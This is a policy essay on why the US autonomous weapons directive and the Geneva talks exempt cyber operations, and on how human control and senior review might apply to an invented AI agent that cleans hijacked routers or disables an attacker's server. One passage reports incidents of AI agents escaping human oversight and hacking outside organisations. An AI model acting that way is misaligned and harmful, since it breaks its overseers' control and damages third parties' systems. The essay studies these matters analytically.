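# Why autonomous weapons rules leave out cyber operations, and whether human control can carry over to them

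## Autonomous weapons rules and autonomous cyber response: the basic terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can choose and attack targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. Governments have been writing and debating special rules for such weapons since the early 2010s. The main US text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09 ("the directive"). The main international forum is a series of meetings in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

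The US directive on autonomous weapons generally requires three senior officials to approve a missile that picks its own target among ships, before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts cyberspace capabilities, so software that picks its own target among the computers of a foreign network needs no such approval. Delegates in Geneva have also mostly left cyber operations out of their talks on autonomous weapons. Other law and other military orders still bind the people who use the software. The weapons debate centres on the idea that people should keep real control over individual attacks. That idea developed in discussions of missiles and drones, and how much of it can carry over to computer networks is an open question.

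The Department of Defense first issued the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in November 2012. The CCW's members held their first informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons in 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over those talks in 2017. The Department reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the exemption for cyber. In June 2026 the president ordered an update within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which was still pending in late July. In November 2026 the CCW's members gave the GGE two more years to draft an instrument but left open whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

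### Selecting, engaging and the loop

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator after someone has activated it.

The 2012 glossary defines target selection as determining that a particular target or group of targets is to be engaged. The 2023 glossary instead uses "identification" of a target for engagement, which sounds closer to spotting a target than to deciding to engage it, though the words "for engagement" still imply a decision. The Department does not define "engage". Its closest entry is for an unintended engagement, which is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, so to engage a target is to use force against it. The force can be non-lethal and non-kinetic, and the 2012 text mentions some forms of electronic attack as an example.

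The Israeli Harpy drone both selects and engages targets. A person decides to launch it, but the drone detects enemy radar emitters, selects which to hit, and attacks and destroys them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) classes the Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A homing missile that a pilot fires at one particular aircraft is a semi-autonomous weapon system, because the missile steers itself but the pilot chose the target. Semi-autonomous systems are meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

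A semi-autonomous weapon may, on its own, find and track possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected and time the shot, but it may not choose the target or target group. The Department counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but not a particular model of tank.

Many writers express the same distinctions by a person's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the directive's categories:

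- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon engages only what an operator has selected. This is the semi-autonomous category.
- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and engages by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The directive's name for this is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.
- With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and engages with no operator placed to step in.

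The directive treats the middle position as a kind of full autonomy, because the weapon still needs no one's input after activation. The operator's only extra power is to interrupt the weapon. That power is useful only if the operator can use it before unacceptable damage occurs, and the Department includes this condition in its definition.

The loop terms describe how people run a machine at least as much as the machine itself. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage, which puts a person in the loop. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Department's definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets rather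 than on the machine's sophistication, so a crude device can be fully autonomous.

### What counts as a cyber operation

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-12* sets out US military doctrine on cyberspace operations, and its 2018 edition is public. The Pentagon revised it in December 2022 but limited the new text to holders of defence access cards, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines 'expeditionary cyberspace operations'* (2023), so details may have changed. The 2018 edition defines a cyberspace operation as the use of cyberspace capabilities (software, devices or techniques) mainly to achieve something in or through computer networks. A soldier taking an online training course uses the network but is not conducting a cyberspace operation.

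"Cyber operation" is also a more useful term than "cyber weapon" because it covers actions that look nothing like the use of a weapon. Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research chose it in 2017 because there was no standard terminology (Vignard, in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*).

Espionage is one of these. The Joint Chiefs call it cyberspace exploitation, which means getting into a network, staying there, mapping it and collecting information, usually without anyone noticing. The term also covers preparing for a later attack.

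Disruption, or cyberspace attack in their terms, takes some function away from a system's users, who eventually notice. An attacker may degrade the system to a set fraction of its capacity, shut it down temporarily or disable it permanently. An attacker may also falsify data so that something in the physical world stops working.

Defence inside one's own network covers hunting for intruders, isolating infected machines, rerouting traffic and restoring what an intruder has damaged. Standing orders authorise most of these actions.

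The last type is what the Joint Chiefs call response actions. Their purpose is defensive, but they take place outside the defended network and "without the permission of the owner of the affected system". Each mission needs its own military order, and some may amount to a use of force.

These categories overlap because they are based on different criteria. Espionage and disruption differ in effect, while internal defence and response actions differ in location and consent. A response action consists of spying on someone's computer, disrupting it, or both, so readers can't tell from the label "defensive" whose computer is affected. The Joint Chiefs classify missions only by the purpose of whoever orders them. If a unit breaks into a foreign server to stop an attack in progress, the mission is defensive, but the same break-in for another purpose is offensive.

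### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a defence ministry guards its networks with an AI agent, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The agent detects an intrusion coming through 400 hijacked routers in 12 countries, whose owners don't know that anything is wrong. The attacker controls the routers from a rented server in a third country. The agent can respond in three ways.

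| Step | Where it acts | What changes there | Place in US doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the traffic | The ministry's own equipment | Firewalls drop everything from the 400 addresses | Internal defence |
| Remove the malware from the routers | 400 devices in 12 countries, all belonging to other people | The agent enters each device and deletes the attacker's code | Response action |
| Disable the server | A machine that the attacker rents | The server stops working, for a time or for good | Response action by means of cyberspace attack |

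An *autonomous cyber response* is software that detects an attack and then acts on computers outside the defender's own networks, without a person approving each case. An agent that cleans the routers or disables the server on its own fits this definition. An agent that only blocks traffic does not, however fast it works or however little anyone supervises it, because blocking is the only step that stays inside the ministry's networks.

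This division depends more on who owns the equipment than on which country it is in. A hijacked router in a dentist's office across the street from the ministry is as much outside the ministry's networks as one on another continent, though the distant router raises additional questions of sovereignty.

Cleaning the routers is harder to classify than disabling the server. If the clean-up works, the owners are better off and never notice. The Joint Chiefs describe defensive measures beyond the network boundary as normally nondestructive, typically affecting the malicious activity and not the machines behind it, and ending when the threat ends. A careful clean-up comes close to fitting that description, but the agent has still entered 400 machines without the owners' permission. If the deletion crashes one of them, a household loses its internet connection, which is a denial effect of the kind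 that defines an attack. Disabling the server is clearly an attack because it is meant to put a machine out of action.

The example also leaves out how the agent learns about the server, since traffic that arrives through a hijacked router carries the router's address. An intelligence service or an internet provider may have supplied the server's address. Otherwise the agent has to look inside at least one router, which means acting on someone else's computer before any of the three options comes up. The Joint Chiefs list finding the source of a threat among the uses of response actions. They also consider attribution (working out who is behind an attack) crucial for most actions outside the defended network, and they expect it to stay difficult for the foreseeable future.

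The loop terms fit the example fairly well. With an officer in the loop, the agent submits a list of 400 addresses and waits for approval. With an officer on the loop, the agent starts cleaning without waiting, and the officer can halt it at, say, the thirtieth router if it works slowly enough for a person to react. An officer out of the loop learns what the agent did only afterward.

Orders given in advance are less clear. Suppose the officer signed an instruction weeks earlier to clean any router that carries a certain piece of malware. In the directive's terms, "any router with this malware" resembles a model of tank more than a particular formation of tanks. By that analogy, the agent would be selecting its own targets, and the signature would not make it semi-autonomous. This is only an analogy, because the directive exempts cyber operations, but the situation is realistic. The Joint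 Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2013), an earlier edition of the same doctrine, already provided for preauthorised actions that run automatically when a threat demands an instant response. That provision covers running and defending networks in general and does not specifically address actions on other people's computers.

### What AI agents can do in 2026

Automatic responses to cyberattacks are older than today's AI. Vignard wrote in 2017 that network defences were already reacting too fast for anyone to observe or control in real time. In a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, machines had to find and patch flawed code within seconds while looking for weaknesses in their opponents' systems. Vignard also recounts an allegation by Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, that there were signs an agency programme called MonsterMind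 could come to include automatic strikes back at the source of an attack. Snowden warned that an error in such a system might start a war by accident.

Vignard asked when an "automated" response becomes an "autonomous" one, and suggested that machine learning separates the two in weapons. The directive's operator-based test gives a different answer. Under that test, a ten-line script that disables the apparent source of every attack without human approval selects and engages targets just as an advanced agent does. Better software can complete a wider range of steps. A script can deal with one known model of router, but 400 assorted devices require software that can adapt as it goes.

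Military cyber units now use agents of that kind, so far mainly on their own networks. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), an October article on the news site DefenseScoop, describes a task force that US Army Cyber Command set up in April. The task force began with agents for a handful of jobs and has since mapped out a complete Cyber Protection Team of agents. In US doctrine, such teams defend networks from the inside. The agents train in a closed test environment and then move gradually into the Army's part of the Defense Department's network, where people check their work and retrain them before the next task. This defensive work corresponds to blocking traffic at home in the invented example.

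The same article mentions incidents in which agents from leading AI companies escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations. These incidents are good evidence that agents can get into strangers' systems with no person guiding them, which is the technical core of both outside steps in the example. Because the intrusions were accidents, though, they are poor evidence that anyone could run a controlled response across 400 routers. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said that none of its own agents had strayed in this way. He credited tight guardrails, which the command plans to reduce gradually as the agents learn.

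## What the US directive on autonomous weapons requires and exempts

The exemption for cyber takes up a single line. In the 2023 directive, the Department of Defense lists seven kinds of thing to which its rules do not apply, starting with "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". It gives no reason. The other six exclusions are:

- unarmed platforms, whether or not they carry a crew or run autonomously
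- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator steers manually, for example by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Most of the exempted items either cannot choose a target or have no weapon to attack it with. Cyberspace capabilities are the only ones, apart perhaps from mines, that can choose and attack a target without an operator.

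### The wording in 2012 and 2023

In 2012 the Department of Defense exempted "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", so a system qualified only if its purpose was cyberspace operations. The 2023 wording drops that condition and exempts "capabilities", which can be smaller than systems, because in the Joint Chiefs' usage a single program or technique is a capability. If an armed drone also carried software for shutting down a radar network, a lawyer applying the 2012 wording would have had to decide whether the software was a system of its own or part of the drone. Under the 2023 wording, the software is exempt whatever carries it, but the drone's missiles are not.

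The two versions probably exempt much the same systems, because the Joint Chiefs define cyberspace operations by the use of cyberspace capabilities. The AI agent in the invented example would be exempt under both. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the reissue made "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. He attributed the timing to a rule that the Department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons, agreed that the new version did not radically change the policy. The new cyber phrase therefore looks more like tidier drafting than a decision to widen the exemption.

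The cyber exemption excludes operations that the directive's scope would otherwise seem to cover. One paragraph earlier, the Department applies the directive to "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force" (kinetic force works by physical impact or blast). If anything done through a network counts as force, disabling a server does, and it would normally be both non-lethal and non-kinetic. The two paragraphs don't contradict each other, since a general rule can have a specific exception, and "non-kinetic" still covers electronic jamming. But the result is odd, because the directive covers a jammer that picks out a radar and silences it by radio but not software that picks out the same radar and silences it through its network connection.

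The directive addresses cyber only as a danger to the weapons it covers. Those weapons must go through repeated cyber testing to show that they can survive attacks through networks, and the Department's definition of a weapon's "failure" includes failures caused by enemy cyberattacks or infiltration of the supply chain.

### What a covered weapon must satisfy

Weapons covered by the directive must meet requirements on their design, testing and use. The main requirement is that their design must leave room for the people who command and operate them to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government white paper that says the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Service also explains that the standard requires broader human involvement in deciding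 how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone over a known stretch of coast, and who understands how the drone behaves, can arguably exercise such judgment without ever seeing the radar it hits.

Testing must be realistic, with adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, and testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour. If engineers change the system after its first operational tests, it needs further testing. For weapons with AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. The Department explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than avoiding all risk by never firing.

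A covered weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and any other limits that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing. The Department mentioned only the timeframe in 2012 and added the geographic area in 2023. These limits matter most for weapons that select their own targets, because a commander can use them to restrict what the weapon can do without knowing in advance what it will find.

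Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's interface easily. It should distinguish the operator's actions from the system's, show the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have had the necessary training. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Lawyers must review each planned purchase or modification for consistency with domestic and international law.

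Weapons that use AI must also meet the Department's five ethical principles for AI. The principle closest to human control is that AI should be "governable", which means engineers must build in the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) describes an October report in which a congressional watchdog found that weapons and other projects with AI do not always adhere closely to the Pentagon's guidelines.

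### Senior review and the uses that skip it

Autonomous weapons also generally need senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it before fielding.

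For all but the largest programmes, formal development begins only after the preliminary design review, when engineers have finished maturing the technology and reducing its risks. Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover the earlier science and technology phase, which Breaking Defense describes as lab work, pre-prototypes and field experiments. A team can therefore build and test an early autonomous weapon before any of these officials has to approve it.

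At the development stage, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon will stay within its limits on time and area, and that its method of selecting targets accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check for test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they require results from tests under realistic conditions, a finished legal review, and monitoring that can detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that might make it fail. Their approval does not cover a later version whose algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved.

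The deputy secretary of defence can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. In 2012 the Department of Defense specified that a waiver could not remove the legal review, but the 2023 text omits this safeguard. The omission probably matters less than it seems, because a waiver under the 2023 text removes only the senior review and its checklist. The general duty to carry out legal reviews and the testing rules are elsewhere in the directive.

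Outsiders can't tell how often officials have used either the review or the waiver. The Pentagon refused to comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress gets more information. According to the Congressional Research Service, it must receive an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, and the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires that it be notified of any waiver. The same act added provisions on legal reviews to the law on the annual report, according to the summary in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

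Some uses need no senior review at all. Paragraph 1.2.d of the directive lists four:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment, not people, in local defence of staffed installations or crewed platforms, when an attack is time-critical or comes in overwhelming numbers
- operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment in defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
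- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, in accordance with Directive 3000.03E, the Department's policy on non-lethal weapons

A typical case of local defence is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches. The Department added the defence of uncrewed vehicles in 2023. It also extended local defence to "networked" weapons, which are located away from the installation they protect. Officials are supposed to document why a weapon qualifies for any of these uses.

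Weapons in these uses are exempt only from the senior review. The requirements on human judgment, testing, limits, interfaces and legal review still apply. The cyber exemption is much broader because it excludes software from the entire directive.

### The invented example without the exemption

Suppose the invented ministry were the US Department of Defense, and the Department deleted the directive's cyber exemption but changed nothing else. Blocking traffic on the ministry's own equipment would hardly count as engaging a target. But if the ministry's agent cleaned the 400 hijacked routers or disabled the attacker's server without a person's approval, it would be unclear whether the agent was an autonomous weapon system.

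The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it can cover the agent only if the agent is a weapon system. The Department takes its definition of that term from its dictionary of military terms, which has long described a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services needed to use them. This description leaves "weapon" undefined.

Some evidence suggests that the Department regards certain software as a weapon. In July 2026, under its secondary name, the Department of War, it issued *DoWI 3600.03* (2026), an instruction on testing "cyberspace effects and enabling capabilities", a category "including cyber weapons". The phrase implies that some of these capabilities are weapons and others are not. A tool for disabling a server seems to be a weapon, but a tool that only deletes malware from a router is harder to call one.

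The list of exclusions offers weaker evidence. If no cyberspace capability could ever be a weapon system, the exclusion for things that are not weapon systems would already cover them all, and the separate cyber line would have no effect. Lawyers usually avoid readings that make a line redundant. But the list overlaps elsewhere, since unarmed platforms have their own line even though they are presumably not weapon systems. The 2012 list also had the cyber line but no general exclusion for non-weapons, so the line may simply have been carried over.

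If the agent is a weapon system at least when it disables the server, officials can use the directive's flow chart to help work out whether it needs senior review. If the answer to any question in the chart is yes, the project can go ahead under ordinary acquisition rules.

| Question in the flow chart | Answer for an agent that disables the server on its own |
|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover the system, or is it only for semi-autonomous use? | No. The system is new, and it selects the server itself |
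| Is it an operator-supervised weapon against equipment that defends crewed platforms or staffed installations from urgent or mass attacks? | Probably not, even if an officer supervises it |
| Is it an operator-supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles or vessels? | No. It defends a ministry's networks |
| Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? | Yes, on the chart's wording |

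Whether the agent's actions count as local defence is a close call. An attack through 400 routers is urgent and arrives in bulk, the ministry's buildings are occupied, and an officer might be able to stop the agent in time. But the directive covers only "local defense to intercept" attacks. Intercepting a missile means hitting the missile, whereas the attacker's server is more like the launcher, and it is in another country. The provision for networked defence doesn't help, because it covers weapons placed away from the installation, not distant targets. Cleaning the routers is closer to interception, since the hostile traffic passes through them, but many are too far away to count as local.

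The agent is most likely to skip senior review through the question about non-lethal force, because shutting down a server normally injures nobody and involves no blast or impact. However, the paragraph behind the chart also requires the use to comply with the policy on non-lethal weapons, a condition the chart leaves out. That policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013), itself excludes "information operations, cyber operations, or any other military capability" that is not explicitly designed, and not primarily used, to incapacitate people or equipment immediately while minimising deaths, permanent injury and unwanted damage.

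The policy is most naturally read as excluding all cyber operations. If so, the agent could not qualify under it and would need senior review.

A lawyer who wanted to avoid the review could make two arguments. The first is that the qualifying words apply to the whole list, so the policy leaves out only cyber tools that lack this design. The policy might cover software that takes a server down for an hour and then restores it, since the Department defines non-lethal weapons partly by their reversible effects. But the phrase "any other" suggests that the drafters had already placed cyber operations among the capabilities that don't fit. The second argument is that an operation is "in accordance with" a policy as long as it breaks none of the policy's rules. An operation outside the policy would meet that condition because it can't break the rules, but the condition would then exclude almost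 nothing.

The history suggests that nobody planned how these texts would interact. When the Department of Defense created the non-lethal route in *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), it cited a 1996 policy on non-lethal weapons. The current non-lethal weapons policy, which leaves out cyber operations, dates from April 2013, and the Department updated the cross-reference in a May 2017 revision of the directive. Because the directive already exempted cyber operations, officials had little reason to check whether the two texts fitted together for software.

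Without the cyber exemption, an agent that disables servers on its own would therefore probably need senior review, though this is arguable. An agent that sends an officer one server's address and waits for approval would be semi-autonomous, so it would not need that review.

Even if the lawyer won, the agent would have to meet every requirement that does not depend on senior review. Its developers would have to test it against attackers who try to fool it, for instance by making a hospital's server look like the source of the attack, and to test any changes made after its first operational tests. The agent would need limits of time and area, and would have to stop or consult its operator when it could not keep to them. Operators would need training, a clear view of what the agent was doing and a way to switch it off. Lawyers would have to review it, and officials would have to record why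 it did not need senior approval. The Department has separate rules for testing cyber tools, as the 2026 instruction shows, but the directive currently imposes none of these duties on them.

Deleting the exemption might not change anything for the router clean-up. If the Department's lawyers decided that a clean-up tool was not a weapon, the directive's requirements, including senior review, still would not apply to it.

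### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the memorandum NSPM-11, President Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year from then on. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, though the 2012 version already had a deadline. The Pentagon had to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, or it would expire in November 2022.

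The White House wants the update to keep pace with AI and to ensure that the military adopts systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not mention the cyber exemption, but its general policy covers cyber tools that use AI because it applies to all AI that national security agencies adopt. Such AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where controllable means that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. The Department could meet that standard for cyber tools by narrowing the exemption or by writing separate rules. The president did not specify which.

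Some in Congress feared that a quick rewrite would weaken the directive. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks to US and allied forces if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. Hegseth had already ordered in January that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the Department would reassess its earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

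By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no updated directive had appeared in public, so the latest public text is still the January 2023 version, which contains the cyber exemption. It is unknown whether any unpublished revision keeps the exemption. The president also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum on sensitive national security issues, so part of the new policy may stay secret.

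Section 251 of the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, describe the change and explain the reasons for it, the Congressional Research Service notes. If the Department changed the cyber exemption, it would have to give the committees an explanation that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 directive contains. The public might not see that explanation, because the duty is to the committees.

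## Why the directive leaves cyber out and which rules apply instead

The Department of Defense has not published a reason for the cyber exemption, but Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, gives one in *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018). He recalls that the drafters left cyber out because they expected that getting any new policy on autonomy through the Pentagon's bureaucracy would be hard enough without it, not because they thought autonomous cyber weapons were unimportant. Adding cyber would have multiplied the complexity and made it "very likely we would have accomplished nothing at all".

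The other explanations are inferred from the exemption's effects or the circumstances of 2012, rather than taken from a drafter's account. The military wanted fast, automated cyber operations and lacked specialists to run them by hand. Cyber operations had their own approval rules. Lawyers doubted that code was always a weapon, and officials kept most cyber work secret. Any of these could be part of the complexity that Scharre had in mind.

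### How far the drafter's account goes

Scharre's account deserves the most weight because he has first-hand knowledge and his admission is unflattering. The drafters took cyber weapons seriously but left them out because covering them might have meant losing the whole policy.

Still, he published that account about six years later, and it explains only the 2012 text. By 2023 the policy was a decade old, so including cyber could no longer have prevented its adoption. Officials may have feared a long negotiation over new wording, especially as the deadline for reissuing the directive had already passed, but that is a guess. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, annotated the new text paragraph by paragraph and did not comment on the exemption. He had promised to remark only on the most significant changes, so his silence suggests only that he saw no major change there.

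He also doesn't explain what made cyber so complex. In the same passage of his book, he gives three reasons why autonomous cyber weapons are hard to think about: secrecy keeps most people from understanding cyberwarfare, states are still working out norms for it, and experts don't agree on what a "cyberweapon" is. He doesn't present these as the drafters' motives.

### Speed and the shortage of specialists

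Soon after the Department released the directive in 2012, Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* linked the exemption to a push to automate offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon wanted to answer threats in real time and had too few specialists to do the work manually. Nextgov's main evidence was Plan X, a Defense Department programme to build a command-and-control system for managing and launching offensive cyber tools. In a request for proposals, the Department asked how planners could mark "instructions and actions that could be autonomously executed without operator monitoring" and how a mission's logic could keep running by itself if communications failed.

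The directive might have conflicted with the request about lost communications. The 2012 text barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets after they lost contact with their operators. A Plan X mission would have complied with that rule if it continued against targets a planner had already picked, but not if it went on to find new ones.

But Nextgov described what the exemption allowed, not why the drafters wrote it. Speed also can't explain why cyber got a complete exemption. The drafters dealt with fast missile attacks by excusing supervised defences only from senior review, and they could have written a similar rule for fast cyber defence. The shortage of specialists is a reason to automate but hardly a reason to skip tests or legal review.

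Some senior officials later wanted machines to make decisions in cyber defence. Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defence, told Scharre that the Pentagon would let machines make targeting decisions in a few kinds of defence, where every incoming attacker is known to be hostile. His examples included missile defence and a cyber counterattack. Brad Tousley, who ran a technology office at DARPA, was more cautious and saw a role for autonomy only in defensive cyber operations.

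Work's condition holds better at sea than in a network. In the invented example, the hostile traffic comes from 400 routers whose owners have done nothing wrong. Work also recognised that a counterattack might disable an industrial control system or crash an airliner that nobody had decided to attack, but he thought automated safeties and human oversight could manage the risk. His remarks show that the idea had support at the top of the Department, but he made them years after the drafters had finished.

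Gregory Allen drew a different inference in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), which is that the policy reflects the broadly accepted use of cyber weapons and missile defences that dozens of militaries already have. That could explain why the directive treats both more lightly, but not why missile defences must still meet its requirements on testing and human judgment while cyber weapons need not.

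### Whether code is a weapon

Some software clearly isn't a weapon, but much of it is hard to classify. The Department's *Law of War Manual*, a handbook for its lawyers, states that not all cyber capabilities are weapons or weapon systems, and it leaves the armed services to specify which ones need legal review. It can also be unclear whether a cyber operation counts as "force." Shutting down a server for an hour might be force or only a nuisance, depending on what the server does and which legal test a lawyer applies.

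This uncertainty makes drafting harder, but the Air Force had worked around it in 2011, the year before the directive, with an instruction on legal reviews of "weapons and cyber capabilities". Because the instruction named both, Air Force lawyers did not have to decide whether a given program was a weapon. It required a review of software meant to disrupt, degrade or destroy an adversary's computers or data, but not of tools meant only to gain access for intelligence. The directive could have taken the same approach.

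Scharre also undercuts this explanation by describing the directive as exempting "cyberweapons", so at least one drafter thought the exemption covered real weapons. Congress took the same view in 2017 when it required reports on any cyber capability "intended for use as a weapon".

More recent writing has moved further from the idea that a weapon must be a physical object. CSIS argued in 2026 that the directive's test is whether something can select and engage targets without further human action, whatever it is made of. On that view, software that directs a strike belongs under the directive as much as the drone that carries it out. CSIS was writing about software that commands drones and other weapons, and it does not propose ending the cyber exemption. But its proposed definition would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include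 an agent that wrecks a server.

### Secrecy

In 2012 the government treated even the general rules for cyber operations as secret. Discussing how a cyber tool finds its target may reveal the flaw it exploits, and the target's owner can then make the tool useless by repairing the flaw. A missile usually loses less of its usefulness when people learn how it works. Cyber officials therefore had a reason to keep their tools away from reviewers elsewhere in the Department.

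Secrecy gave them a weaker reason to oppose a published policy. A rule that cyber weapons must undergo realistic tests and have a way to be stopped discloses nothing about any particular weapon. The Department also keeps the results of its senior reviews of missiles and drones secret, and it could have put sensitive cyber requirements in a classified annex. In 2026 the White House ordered one such annex on AI in national security and issued another on cyber operations against criminal groups. That July, the Department published an instruction on testing cyber capabilities. Secrecy is probably a better explanation for why outsiders can't check the rules that apply in place of the directive than for why the directive exempts cyber.

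### Who may order a cyber operation

The timing suggests that cyber may have had its own approval channel. President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), on US cyber operations, in October 2012, about a month before the Pentagon issued the directive on autonomous weapons. The text of PPD-20 became public only in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published a copy that Edward Snowden had leaked.

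Under PPD-20, an operation needed the president's specific approval if it was reasonably likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States or serious harm to its foreign policy. The policy's category for defensive operations with effects outside government networks would have included both the router clean-up and the disabling of the server in the invented example. In an emergency, the defence secretary could act against an imminent or ongoing attack without waiting for the president, under procedures the president had approved beforehand.

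President Trump replaced PPD-20 in August 2018 with a memorandum, NSPM-13. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a 2020 speech that it allows the president to delegate well-defined authority to the defence secretary for time-sensitive cyber operations. Approval can therefore come faster and from a lower level than under PPD-20. Because the memorandum is still secret, the public can't tell how precisely an approved plan must identify its targets, or whether a standing delegation could cover software that chooses targets.

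*Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum of 12 August, shows the White House's more recent approach to approval. It brings private companies into operations against foreign criminal networks, partly for their "scale, speed, and capacity". According to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), vetted US contractors may carry out surveillance and "cyber effects operations" under the government's direction, control and oversight.

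These companies need the government's express written approval before any cyber effects operation. The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, concludes from this that the memorandum seems to avoid authorising private firms to "hack back", or break into their attackers' systems. Wiley also finds the requirement similar in many ways to the approval process for offensive operations under NSPM-13. The requirement would stop a contractor's agent from attacking a server on its own initiative. It would restrain the agent less if an official had signed an approval that described a class of servers and left the agent to find them.

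So cyber operations had a separate approval channel in 2012, and it went up to the president, higher than senior review does. PPD-20 may have persuaded Pentagon officials that cyber needed no more rules, though no drafter has cited it as a reason. A second layer of approval was not unusual. In the 2023 text, the Department describes senior review as "supplementary to the requirements in other applicable policies". The directive applies to missiles, for example, even though commanders already need authority to fire them.

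### Approving an operation and approving a design

The missile needs both kinds of approval because the officials are deciding different things. Someone who approves an operation decides whether to do a particular thing at a particular time, based on the target, the expected effect, the legal basis and the likely diplomatic trouble. Approving a design means trusting a machine with a type of decision, possibly for years. Whether to do that depends on how the machine recognises targets, how often it errs, how easily an enemy can fool it and whether people can stop it.

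If a tool makes no choices of its own, approving the operation can provide most of the human control. Scharre gives the example of Coreflood, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that the FBI took down. The FBI redirected the infected computers to servers under friendly control, which automatically sent them a command to stop. The servers ran without supervision, but people had already decided what they would do and to which botnet.

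Suppose a commander in the invented example approves an order to remove the attacker's malware from any router taking part in the attack. A lawyer might find nothing wrong with the order. But the malware resembles a maintenance tool that an internet provider has installed on its customers' routers, and the agent deletes that tool from 3,000 routers, most of which had nothing to do with the attack. Nobody could have found this fault by studying the order, but the developers might have found it by testing the agent on routers with harmless software that resembles the malware.

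A good design doesn't make up for a bad order, either. An agent that passed every test could be ordered to disable a server in an allied country whose government had not been warned, and it could do so exactly as designed. The directive's senior review would not prevent that, because the reviewers approve a weapon, not each later use of it.

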